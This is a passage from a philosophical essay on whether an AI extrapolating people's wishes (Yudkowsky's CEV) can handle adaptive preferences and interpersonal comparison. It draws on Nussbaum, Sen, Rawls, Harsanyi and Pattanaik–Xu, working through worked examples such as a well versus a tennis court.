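David Enoch made a related objection in 2005. We change the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, but he saw no similar reason to improve people's desires first if those desires determine what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information lets people respond to what an option is really like instead of what they wrongly imagine. You can find out which ice cream someone likes best by cleaning their palate between flavours and running the test blind, without deciding in advance which flavour they ought to prefer.

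Sobel's reply is convincing about knowledge. We don't need a theory of justice to say that Sunita should know what sorting is like before anyone relies on her view of it. Removing her fear might be justified in the same way, if fear makes her overestimate how bad the consequences of complaining would be. But making her more patient would not give her a more accurate picture of either job, and neither would giving more weight to her in-laws than to Datania. Nussbaum's objection is much stronger against those parts of CEV.

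### Did they prefer something better all along?

Harriet Baber thinks Nussbaum's examples do not call for an outside standard. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* she defines a preference as a disposition to choose. On this definition, a woman prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, even if she never longs for it. Baber gives her own diet as an example. She no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would eat them if they did not make her gain weight.

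Baber suggests these rankings for two of the women Nussbaum met:

| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better job, without frustration | A home, without beatings |
| 2 | Her present job, without frustration | A home, with occasional beatings |
| 3 | Her present job, with frustration | No home and no beatings |

Jayamma could not get a better job, so she avoided pointless frustration about the one she had. Vasanti believed, with good reason, that she had to choose between a violent husband and living on the street. When her own family unexpectedly took her in, she chose a home without beatings. In Baber's view, both women were badly off because they could not get what they preferred, and neither had a deformed preference.

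Baber explains the women in Andhra Pradesh in the same way. They found out what was possible and began to demand what they had preferred all along. She contrasts them with the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom became attached to their captors, refused help from the government and defended the robbers afterwards. Baber thinks these hostages' preferences really had changed, because they were not eager to escape when they could, whereas Nussbaum's women took their chances when they came.

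Some of Nussbaum's evidence supports Baber. She remarks that in just a few weeks women learned to want employment rights, property rights and clean water. They are more likely to have changed their minds that quickly about what was possible than about what they had always valued.

Baber extends the argument to people's standards. In a survey she cites, at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that a man may be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many of them were describing the local rules because they had never considered any others. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it, which fits her view that people change their standards when they learn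 how others live.

New laws, campaigns or a better idea among respondents of what interviewers wanted to hear could also explain the change. In many of the countries, women with paid jobs were at least as likely to justify beating as women without them, although one might expect paid work to bring women into contact with other ways of living.

Baber's argument is strongest against the assumption that women who put up with bad conditions must have stopped preferring anything better. It is less helpful for telling old wants from new ones, because if a woman prefers whatever she would choose with full information, any new choice that results from information counts as evidence of an old preference. On this view, someone who learns about opera at fifty and comes to love it would count as having preferred it all his life.

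Baber also accepts that some women may know about other moral codes and still prefer one that subordinates them. Suppose Sunita, with full information, prefers to live in such a community, in a town where men earn more than women. Baber treats fairness as a separate question from well-being, so she could still say that Sunita's pay is unfair. But on her account, Sunita is better off in the town she prefers. Nussbaum would say that Sunita lacks something every woman has a right to, whatever she prefers.

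### Can anyone be fully informed?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. He thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one life may prevent them from experiencing another as they otherwise would have. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what it would be like to have their first kiss ever with someone else.

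Sunita has a similar problem if she tries to compare a life of patient acceptance with a life as a union organiser. To know the patient life from the inside, she would have to be unaware of much that the organiser knows. Sobel considers having her live the lives one after another, forgetting each before the next, and restoring all her memories at the end. But the process might drive her mad, and an organiser who suddenly remembers having been patient may judge that life quite differently from the woman who lived it.

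Sobel also objects that fully informed versions of a person at different ages may give conflicting advice, and that a perfected version might find ordinary life so limited that she thinks her actual self would be better off dead.

Rosati's objections concern how a person relates to her fully informed self. In a review of her work, Norlin (1995) illustrates the first with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. A fully informed version of her would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the real person has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a pie that a chocolate-loving self would enjoy. Rosati also argues that a self who could fully appreciate every possible life would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

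Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a person is hard to imagine, and that we could instead ask what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This would keep the informed Sunita recognisably like the real one. But her limited schooling may limit how much she can understand, and therefore how far her preferences could be corrected.

Gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument assumes the ideal judge must never make a mistake. Muehlhauser and Williamson make a similar point in defence of CEV. Philosophers such as Railton try to define what is good for a person, so they need an answer that is correct in every case. An AI would use an extrapolation only to find out what is good for her, and it could tolerate some errors.

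Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that the AI could model many versions of the same person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade votes in a parliament. This would settle conflicts between her selves at different ages, and no version would have to live several lives and forget them. They therefore think the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections, though perhaps not the worry that an ideal self would wish the real one dead. They also warn that the result may depend on which versions get a seat. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection could fill the parliament with insane versions of her.

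Adaptation makes the choice of members harder still. Suppose the AI models 100 possible futures for Sunita and gives her future self in each of them one vote. Women rarely find better work in her town, so in 90 of these futures she stays at the factory and grows more patient, and in ten she finds a fairer job. The 90 would outvote the ten, unless the ten cared enough to trade away their votes on other matters. But the 90 would have a majority only because Sunita's chances of finding better work were poor. The AI could give more seats to the future selves who found fairer jobs, but it would need a reason.

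### Would she regret it?

Perhaps the AI could avoid choosing between these versions by asking which decision Sunita would later regret. Predictable regret is important in Yudkowsky's CEV, and Fred would regret choosing the empty box.

But people adapt to new circumstances as well as old ones. If Sunita stays at the factory, she may come to think women who demand men's wages are greedy. If she moves to a job with equal pay, she may come to think she was foolish to put up with less. In that case, she won't regret whichever life the AI gives her, and that life will pass the test.

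An AI could even pass the test by changing Sunita. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon her career, goals and loved ones but leaves her happier over her lifetime. Taking it could still be worse for her if she would rather keep those attachments. A similar pill might leave Sunita delighted with 300 rupees a day for the rest of her life, and she would never regret taking it.

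In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky says that if a heroin-addicted version of himself thought heroin was a great idea, that would not be a reason to give him heroin. He suggests that an extrapolation should use a person's present values to judge future experiences, including the experience of having new desires. That would rule out the heroin and probably the pill. But Sunita's present values may already have adapted, so relying on them may preserve the adaptation the AI was supposed to correct. If the AI relies on her later values instead, it can produce the approval it needs.

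A better test would compare changes in both directions. Nussbaum observes that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to domestic violence, do not want to go back. She says that none of her stories about such women could plausibly run in reverse. In Elster's example, by contrast, people prefer whichever of the city or the country they currently live in.

Some women do return to wearing a veil or to working only at home, but Nussbaum replies that they rarely want to take the choice away from all women. She mentions Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making it compulsory.

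This is much better evidence than a lack of regret, because the women have experienced both ways of life. But people tend to value things more once they have them. In the same comment, Yudkowsky notes that losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Sunita might refuse to go back from 500 rupees to 300 simply because she had got used to the money. An AI would also have to consider women who moved from equal to unequal pay. If they still wanted equal pay many years later, while women who moved the other way never wanted to return, habit would be a poor explanation for both results.

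Nussbaum does not treat this test as decisive. She admits that people seem to get used to living with or without nature, and this makes her less confident that a relationship with nature belongs on her list of capabilities, but she keeps it there.

### Where extrapolation needs another standard

Suppose an AI extrapolated Sunita's wishes many times, each time changing the order of the conditions, the people she grew up with and the starting age. If she wanted equal pay in nearly every case, the AI could conclude without a theory of justice that her present acceptance of unequal pay was a poor guide to what she would want. This result is likely if she is wrong about what other factories pay, or if her acceptance conflicts with a principle she holds more firmly. If Baber is right about the women Nussbaum met, more knowledge would correct many of the preferences that others have called adaptive.

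If the extrapolations disagreed, Yudkowsky would call this "spread" and have the AI leave the question open. That is a sensible precaution for an AI that might be wrong, but Sunita would continue to earn 300 rupees a day. The AI could instead start from equal pay and wait for strong evidence that she wanted less. It could not use her extrapolated wishes to choose between these starting points, because it is uncertain what those wishes are.

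The extrapolations might also agree that she should earn less than the men. She could have her facts right, hold consistent views, admire patience and have grown up among people who felt the same. CEV would then treat her acceptance as a clear and settled wish. To tell her apart from the monk who chose poverty, the AI would still need a standard for judging the options she had.

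## What should an extrapolation count and compare across people?

So far the AI has had to extrapolate only Sunita's wishes. If it acts for everyone, it also has to decide between people whose wishes conflict, which requires some way of comparing what each of them would gain.

### How CEV weighs wishes

CEV compares people by their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people whose extrapolated wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly about their wishes or base them on a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less.

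Yudkowsky gives no formula, but he says a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If an AI simply added up the strengths of people's preferences, the smaller group's would have to be, on average, more than six times as strong as the larger group's to outweigh them.

Counting the strength of people's preferences protects minorities who care a great deal. Arbital gives the example of people who strongly oppose hurting animals. Even a few of them could prevent it, because most other people would gain little from it.

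Counting the strength of people's preferences can also settle disputes that voting cannot. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal must choose between a well, a clinic and a road. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the clinic, then the road, then the well, and Cal prefers the road, then the well, then the clinic. Two of the three prefer the well to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the road, and two prefer the road to the well, so every option loses to another. If Cal cares far more than the others, counting strength could settle the choice. But as Baum points out, the AI would then have to compare the strength of Cal's preferences with that of Ana's, which requires more than their rankings.

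### The well and the tennis court

Suppose a council can pay for one project in a settlement of ten people. Six of them have drunk from a pond all their lives and are often ill. Each of the six has a desire of strength 1 for a clean well. The other four have piped water, and each has a desire of strength 5 for a tennis court. Adding up the strengths gives 6 for the well and 20 for the court.

The numbers are invented, and the evidence that deprivation weakens people's wants is thinner than many writers assume, so nobody knows how often a real AI would face such a case. Strong wishes can also come from persuasion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI platform may help to produce the preferences it satisfies, for instance through personalised persuasion. A company that builds tennis courts could send advertisements to the people uphill until their interest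 rose from 1 to 5. An AI that added up the strengths of people's wishes would then reward the company for its campaign. The paper argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, and presents this as an extension of Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities.

CEV would not necessarily build the court. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and the six people by the pond might object to losing their well, in which case the AI might build nothing. That is cautious, but it leaves four people with piped water and six with the pond. CEV also sets a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about, so the result could depend on whether the AI treats the well as a new building or as a way to prevent disease.

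### Weighing the extrapolated strengths

A defender of CEV can reply that 1 and 5 are the wrong numbers, because Yudkowsky's rule applies to extrapolated wishes, not present ones. If the six people knew that the pond was making their children ill, each might want the well with a strength of 8, for a total of 48.

The four people uphill might change their minds as well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) distinguishes people's preferences about their own welfare from their preferences all things considered, which include their moral views. Someone uphill might get more out of a tennis court than out of a neighbour's well and still think the well should come first. CEV extrapolates people's moral views too, so all ten might end up wanting the well.

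This is a good reply if the six want the well only faintly because they don't know that the pond is making them ill. If the court keeps its total of 20, each of them needs a strength of more than 3⅓ for the well to win. Learning about the illness could easily make them want it that much, but it may not if they think of clean water as something for the people uphill, much as Sunita might think that men ought to earn more. The people uphill would also know more and think faster. They might discover how much tennis would do for their health and friendships, and want the court with a strength of 9. Each of the six would then need a strength of more than 6.

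The reply also assumes that the AI can measure everyone's strengths on the same scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by Harsanyi that bears on this. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

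U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the first person's utility from outcome x, and w₁ is the weight the AI gives it. The theorem does not fix the weights, and people's choices cannot either. If you multiply all the utilities of one of the six by four, she will still prefer the same things and accept the same gambles, so her choices cannot show whether her wish for the well has a strength of 1 or 4. But if you do this for all six, the well gets 24 and beats the court.

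That does not make all comparisons between people arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that one person finds it inconvenient to wear a mask, and that another will fall severely ill if he doesn't. Most of us would give more weight to avoiding the illness, but they argue that such comparisons need a further moral justification, which utility theory cannot supply. Here we seem to compare what would happen to each person, without having to measure how strongly each of them feels. Similarly, Arbital's advice on helping a large group suggests that you could at least give pizza to "the starving ones", who may not be the people who want pizza most.

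An AI could avoid comparing feelings by giving everyone the same amount of influence to spend. Arbital mentions one such model, Nick Bostrom's parliament, in which members can spend more of their limited influence on the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose each of the ten people gets 100 points to spend across all the council's decisions. People who feel strongly about everything would no longer have an advantage. But the six may also need food, medicine, schooling and much else. If each of them spends 10 points on each of ten pressing needs, the well gets 60 points. The four people uphill have few other needs, so they can each spend 50 points on the court, giving it 200.

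Some people's wishes do not fit on any such scale. Baum describes "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain level, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If an AI records both wishes as infinitely strong, it cannot decide between them, but if it caps their strength, it misrepresents what both people believe.

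### Counting votes, goods or shortfalls

The council could compare the ten people in other ways. It could give each of them one vote. It could set a floor of primary goods and help whoever falls below it. Or it could measure how far each person falls short of a basic capability, such as being able to get enough clean water.

Suppose the floor is £200 a month, including the value of public services. The six people by the pond have £150 each and the people uphill have £600. The well would give each of the six a service worth £60 a month, bringing them to £210. Suppose also that a person needs to be able to get 50 litres of clean water a day, and that each of the six can get only 10, by boiling pond water.

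| What the AI counts | For the well | For the court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of present wishes | 6 | 20 | Court |
| Votes | 6 | 4 | Well |
| People it raises above the floor | 6 | 0 | Well |
| Shortfall in clean water it removes | 240 litres a day | 0 | Well |

All three alternatives favour the well, but small changes to the example would make their results differ. If four people lived by the pond and six lived uphill, the court would win a vote by six to four, although the pond would be no safer. The court would also win if two of the original six had lost interest in the well and voted for tennis. A vote ignores how strong people's wishes are, but it still depends on people having them.

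AI developers already use a form of voting. Many train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that pooling these judgments in the usual way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking. They warn that if most of the people judging miss a certain kind of discrimination, the chatbot may learn to ignore it too. They suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect most, who often know more about it.

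The floor of primary goods does not depend on anyone's wishes or on how many people live uphill. But suppose the people by the pond had £250 each, and the ground was so polluted that no household could afford to drill deep enough for clean water. They would be above the floor, so the AI would see no reason to build the well. Measuring only goods leaves out the polluted ground, which is a conversion factor.

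Measuring the shortfall in clean water would still favour the well, but it may give too little weight to what people want. Suppose the six know all about the pond and would rather have a road to the clinic. An AI that measured only water would build the well anyway. It could also measure access to medical care, but then it would have to compare a shortfall in water with a shortfall in care. Play is also on Nussbaum's list, so people uphill with nowhere to play would have a shortfall too.

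### Interests and fair choices

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares similar measures as possible aims for AI, including doing what a person asks, what they would want if they were informed and rational, and what is objectively in their interest. He doubts that an AI should rely on people's preferences as they stand, partly because those preferences may be adaptive. Informed preferences would avoid many errors, but he points out that on some accounts of rationality, a fully informed and rational person can still want to harm themselves or others.

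An AI that served people's interests would promote goods such as health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy and friendship. Gabriel sees much to recommend this and notes that people in different cultures have endorsed measures based on capabilities. *Positive Alignment* goes further, calling an approach based only on preferences "structurally inadequate" because preferences are unstable. It describes flourishing as a network of capabilities and conditions, including health, agency, social connection and material security.

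Counting interests also helps people who cannot form the relevant wishes. Yudkowsky worries that an infant's extrapolated volition might be too simple to include a wish for the kind of rescue adults would want for it. This is one reason he prefers to extrapolate humankind together, so that other people's wishes for the infant count. Infants would probably do well this way, because most people care about them. But a severely impaired adult with no family would also depend on other people's concern, and Nussbaum objected to theories of justice that postpone such people's claims. An AI that compared people's capabilities or interests would count that adult directly.

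Gabriel nevertheless thinks that interests are an incomplete guide. Stealing may be in your interest, but that does not entitle you to steal. An AI also needs principles for deciding whose interests count and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. In the settlement, clean water serves the health of six people, and tennis would serve the health and friendships of four. Most people would put the water first, but a list of interests isn't enough to work out how much more the water matters.

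Gabriel therefore looks for fair ways of choosing principles, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance. He tentatively suggests that people who did not know their own wealth or status might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. Under a strong version of this principle, an AI would count as aligned only if it brought the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

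However, Harsanyi used a similar veil to argue for adding up everyone's utility with equal weights. Suppose you have an equal chance of being any of the ten people and want the highest expected satisfaction. You would choose the court, because a four in ten chance of gaining 5 has an expected value of 2, while the well's six in ten chance of gaining 1 has an expected value of 0.6. Rawls's parties would probably choose the well, because they compare primary goods and give priority to the people who have least. People who don't know who they are can't favour themselves, but they still have to decide what to count.

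### Negotiated standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for each role an AI might play, instead of having one AI add up everybody's preferences. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. People's preferences would be evidence about what the standards should be, not what the AI tries to maximise.

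The ten people might agree that the council's AI should pay for essential services before leisure. The people uphill could accept this without deciding how many units of satisfaction they would get from tennis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that people are far more likely to agree on rules like this than on a way of comparing everyone's preferences.

But people bring adapted expectations to a negotiation too. The six might gratefully accept a shared tap that runs for two hours a day. They would gain from almost any change, whereas the people uphill could wait. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider one account of fairness that requires everyone to benefit compared with a starting position that was itself fair. Deciding whether it was fair for the six to start with a polluted pond would require a metric for comparing their position with that of the people uphill.

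On another account, each person must receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. This gives the six more protection, because "you are used to the pond" is a poor reason to leave them with it. Their readiness to accept the tap does not settle the matter either. When people cannot reach an actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the one they would reach hypothetically. An AI would then have to work out what people would accept, which raises many of the same difficulties as extrapolation.

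### A floor for the AI's conduct

In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that some standards should not depend on what people want or negotiate. They propose that an AI should aim at competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond these requirements, the AI could adapt to different cultures and values.

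Researchers can test each part of the floor without relying on people's approval. For instance, they can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens, or judge its medical advice by whether patients recover. Kazeev and Phan compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods and claim only "an objectivity of means, not of ends" for it.

The floor is only partly comparable to primary goods, because Rawls used primary goods to compare people's shares, while the floor describes how an AI should behave towards anyone. Two people may gain very different amounts from equally accurate and honest help.

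*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) applies Sen's point about goods to technology, arguing that anyone assessing an AI tool should look at the conditions that determine what people can do with it. Suppose an AI tells two women to boil their drinking water. One can turn on her cooker, but the other has to spend two hours collecting wood. The advice is equally true for both, so making an AI accurate and honest does not answer Sen's objection.

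Sen's objection is weaker against Kazeev and Phan's floor than against a measure that looks only at income, because their floor requires competence. They would judge advice by its results, and they consider it incompetent to ignore a user's circumstances. An AI that told a woman without fuel to boil her water would fail by their standard.

But Kazeev and Phan also let the user's goal determine which result matters. If the woman by the pond asks how to carry water without hurting her back, a better yoke would be a competent answer, and the AI could meet every part of the floor without anyone mentioning a well. Where people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan accept that different values can legitimately lead to different choices. So the floor doesn't settle the choice between the well and the court either, because an AI could give accurate, honest and competent help with both.

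Obeying the same rule may also harm some people more than others. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2019 survey in which 54 per cent of citizens in Lebanon said they had used personal connections to get public services. They regard such habits as a rational response to bad institutions, but don't want AI to strengthen those institutions by helping people get round the rules. That is a good reason for the limit. But suppose the council's engineer visits the people uphill when they ask, and visits the people by the pond only if they know someone in his office. An AI that refuses to help anyone use connections would then leave only the people by the pond without an engineer.

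### Could people choose the metric themselves?

A defender of CEV can accept that people should be compared by their capabilities. If that view is right, people who knew more and had thought better would presumably come to see this, and CEV allows them to rewrite the procedure. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to find a moral argument so compelling that anyone with an open mind would have to accept it, but he says that if there were one, CEV would adopt its conclusion "on the next round".

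Arbital makes a similar reply to people who want CEV to extrapolate the wishes of animals or other intelligent species. If including them is a good idea, extrapolated humans can always do so later, while designers who include them at the start may build in a mistake. This is the strongest argument for leaving capabilities out of the starting design. Nussbaum's list might contain unnoticed errors, and a procedure that people can revise is more likely to correct them than one that treats the list as final.

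But to choose the metric, people would need a procedure that already weighs their views against one another. Baum argues that designers cannot leave an AI to work out whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them, because the AI needs answers before it can consult anyone. A reader's comment on Arbital's article lists several possible answers to the first question. The AI could give equal weight to everyone now alive or to everyone who has ever lived, or it could weight people by their present influence. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) likewise argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views "merely relocates" moral commitments rather than avoiding them.

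Suppose that, after extrapolation, the ten people still disagree about how the AI should compare them. The six by the pond mildly prefer that it use capabilities, each with a strength of 1. The four uphill strongly prefer that it add up the strengths of people's preferences, each with a strength of 5. If the AI starts by adding up strengths, that rule wins by 20 to 6 and stays in place. If it starts by counting votes, capabilities win by six to four. The outcome depends on the starting rule, even though the people's opinions are the same in both cases.

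The rule for failed negotiations can matter just as much. Following a point by Thomas Cederborg, Yudkowsky added a warning to Arbital's article in 2023 about a version of the parliament in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If an ordinary dictator would give you a life worth 1 and a cruel one a life worth −100, the expected value of your life is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The cruel minority could therefore demand every resource in return for not creating their hell, and everyone else would have reason to agree, even though the rule seems fair because it gives each person an equal chance of becoming dictator.

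Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point matters. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the programmers have to choose an initial procedure good enough to find a better one. He also allows that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and says he would be content with any that made a nice place to live. But the people by the pond and the people uphill may disagree about which places are nice, and the AI would need a metric to judge between them.

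Baum's own example gives the defender of CEV some support. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them, so people can use a biased procedure to make it less biased. But women had to wait until enough men agreed. Arbital accepts something similar for animals, saying that people who want to protect them should expect to use some of their influence to do so. If the same applied to the choice of metric, the six would have to use what little influence they have to get a fairer comparison, or hope that the people uphill would use theirs.

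Designers could reduce this risk by trying several starting rules. Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV might survey the possible starting points and their results, and see whether one stands out as best. If adding up strengths, counting votes and sharing out influence equally all led people to choose capabilities, the AI's starting rule would hardly matter. If the results differed, as they do for these ten people, the designers' choice of rule could determine whether the well or the tennis court wins.

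## Can capabilities be ranked or turned into a number?

In the settlement by the pond, access to clean water was the only capability anyone measured, so the council never had to weigh it against another. But if some people lack clean water and others cannot get to a doctor, an AI that compares people by their capabilities needs an index that combines the two kinds of access.

Sen conceded in 1979 that finding an index of capabilities was a serious problem, much like the one Rawls faced in combining primary goods. In his lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) called the weighting of capabilities "inescapably evaluational". We can measure how much water people can get and how far they can travel, but to say how many litres are worth a trip to the clinic, we have to judge what matters in a life.

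### How far a partial ranking goes

Sen thought we could often manage without a complete index. Suppose three women differ in how much clean water they can get and how often they can travel.

| | Litres of clean water a day | Trips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tara | 40 | 20 |
| Usha | 30 | 10 |
| Vani | 20 | 50 |

Tara can get more water and make more trips than Usha, so she is better off however much water and trips are each worth. Economists say that Tara's bundle dominates Usha's. Neither of them dominates Vani, who can get the least water but make the most trips. A partial ranking puts Tara above Usha but doesn't rank Vani against either of them.

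If people roughly agree on the weights, we can rank some of the remaining pairs. Suppose everyone accepts that a daily litre is worth between one and three monthly trips. If it is worth one, Usha scores 40 and Vani 70. If it is worth three, Usha scores 100 and Vani 110. Vani also scores higher at every weight in between, so we can rank her above Usha without choosing an exact weight. We still cannot rank Tara and Vani, because Tara scores lower than Vani if a litre is worth one trip (60 to 70) but higher if it is worth three (140 to 110).

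If the council wants to help whoever is worst off, the partial ranking is enough to identify Usha, even though it doesn't rank Tara against Vani. If Usha moves away and the council can help only one of the other two, it can't use the partial ranking to choose between them. In 1979 Sen did not claim that a partial ranking would always be enough, and he expected a society's conventions to help fill the gaps.

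### Counting options

A capability is an opportunity, so anyone who measures capabilities has to put a value on having a choice. Economists usually value a set of options by its best member. Sen points out that, by this measure, a shopper who loses every option except her favourite is exactly as well off as before, although she no longer has a choice.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to measure freedom itself, apart from how good the chosen option is. They proposed three conditions, which Foster (2010) explains and re-proves in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. Suppose the options are jobs:

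- Any two menus with a single job on them offer equal freedom. Someone who can only teach is as free as someone who can only nurse.
- A menu of two jobs offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new job to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change which menu offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions leave only one possible ranking, in which the longer menu always offers more freedom. By the single-job condition, "teach" ties with "nurse", and adding "farm" to both makes "teach or farm" tie with "nurse or farm". In the same way, "farm" ties with "cook", and adding "nurse" to both makes "nurse or farm" tie with "nurse or cook". So "teach or farm" ties with "nurse or cook", although the two menus have no job in common. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same length tie. And because "teach or farm" offers more freedom than "teach",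 adding "nurse" to both shows that "teach, farm or nurse" offers more than "teach or nurse". So menus of three jobs offer more freedom than menus of two, and the same reasoning applies to longer menus.

Sen objected that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three fine ones. A prisoner choosing between three kinds of beating, for example, does not have as much freedom as a graduate choosing between three job offers. The objection is convincing, and Foster traces the problem to the condition on single-job menus, which makes the quality of options irrelevant. He also shows that relaxing the other two conditions hardly helps. Even if an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower, and adding the same option to two menus only has to preserve their order, we still have to count options, though we may stop counting at some maximum.

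We could account for the quality of options by using the person's preferences, but then adapted preferences affect the result. The woman in the town without evening buses has lost interest in the class across the valley, so by her current preferences, a bus to the class would not improve her best option. Foster describes another approach for people who might come to want different things. It lists several preference orderings that a person might have, and ranks one menu at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good on every ordering. If one of the woman's possible orderings puts the class first, the bus increases her freedom even though she does not want to go now.

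Someone then has to decide which orderings belong in the list. If it contains only her present preferences, the bus again counts as worthless. If it contains every logically possible ordering, one menu ranks at least as high as another only when it includes every option on the other, so most pairs are left unranked.

Combining freedom and preference in one ranking is also difficult. A ranking should be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that preferences could supplement freedom of choice. It proves that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom, in which case the preferences add little.

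### Two people and two bundles

Even dominance, the least controversial part of a partial ranking, causes trouble once people are allowed to disagree about what matters. Pattanaik and Xu (2007) proved this in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*. They wanted to compare the living standards of different people by their functionings, and considered these requirements:

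- Dominance: a person with more of every functioning is at least as well off, whoever she is.
- Minimal relativism: there are at least two people for whom some pair of bundles ranks in opposite orders, because the people have different values or their communities have different norms.
- Continuity: if one situation is clearly better than another, it stays better after a small enough change.

No transitive ranking can meet all of them. To see why, suppose that Maya and Joel each have a score for health and a score for schooling. Maya cares more about health, so she is better off with 8 for health and 4 for schooling than with 4 and 8. Joel cares more about schooling, so he is better off with 4 and 8. By continuity, we can take a little from each person's better bundle without changing these judgements. If 0.1 is too much, a smaller amount will do. The table gives health first and schooling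 second.

| Person and bundle | Comparison | Person and bundle | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya with 7.9 and 3.9 | is better off than | Maya with 4 and 8 | She cares more about health |
| Maya with 4 and 8 | is at least as well off as | Joel with 3.9 and 7.9 | She has more of both |
| Joel with 3.9 and 7.9 | is better off than | Joel with 8 and 4 | He cares more about schooling |
| Joel with 8 and 4 | is at least as well off as | Maya with 7.9 and 3.9 | He has more of both |

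The last line ends where the first began, so if the ranking were transitive, Maya with 7.9 and 3.9 would be better off than herself. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) gives a more general form of this argument and applies it to ordinary choices such as buying a car.

The conflict arises when an index uses each person's own weights. Suppose Maya counts health twice and Joel counts schooling twice. Joel has 8 for health and 4 for schooling, so he scores 16. Maya has 7.9 for health and 3.9 for schooling, so she scores 19.7. An AI using this index would treat Joel as worse off than Maya, although he is healthier and better educated.

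We therefore have to give something up. If we drop dominance, we can accept that Joel is worse off because he is further from the life he wants. But that makes people's shares depend on how hard they are to please, which both Rawls and Sen wanted to avoid. If we drop continuity, we could add up each person's scores with the same weights and use personal values only to break exact ties. Maya's bundles of 8 and 4 and of 4 and 8 both add up to 12, so her preference for the first would rank it higher. But if either bundle had a hundredth of a point less health, her preference would no longer count.

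Dropping relativism seems the most reasonable choice. The AI would use one set of weights for everybody, just as Sen expected a society's conventions to supply one set for its members. This works within one society, but minimal relativism also covers differences between communities. If Maya's society has conventions that favour health and Joel's has conventions that favour schooling, an AI that uses each society's own index will produce the same cycle when it compares the two people. Sen accepted that any use of basic capabilities would depend on culture, but this is harder to accept for an AI that acts for all of humankind than for a national government.

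Leaving some pairs unranked does not solve the problem by itself. The argument depends only on the four comparisons in the table, so a partial ranking that includes them is also inconsistent. Comparing resources, as Rawls does, leads to a similar problem. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) finds that even dominance leads to incoherence if a theory also respects each person's own view of a good life.

An AI could keep the two judgements separate. It could use shared weights to decide whether Maya or Joel needs help more, then let the person it helps choose between a clinic and a course. It would never combine the two judgements into a single ranking of everyone's situation.

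### When everyone would rather have something else

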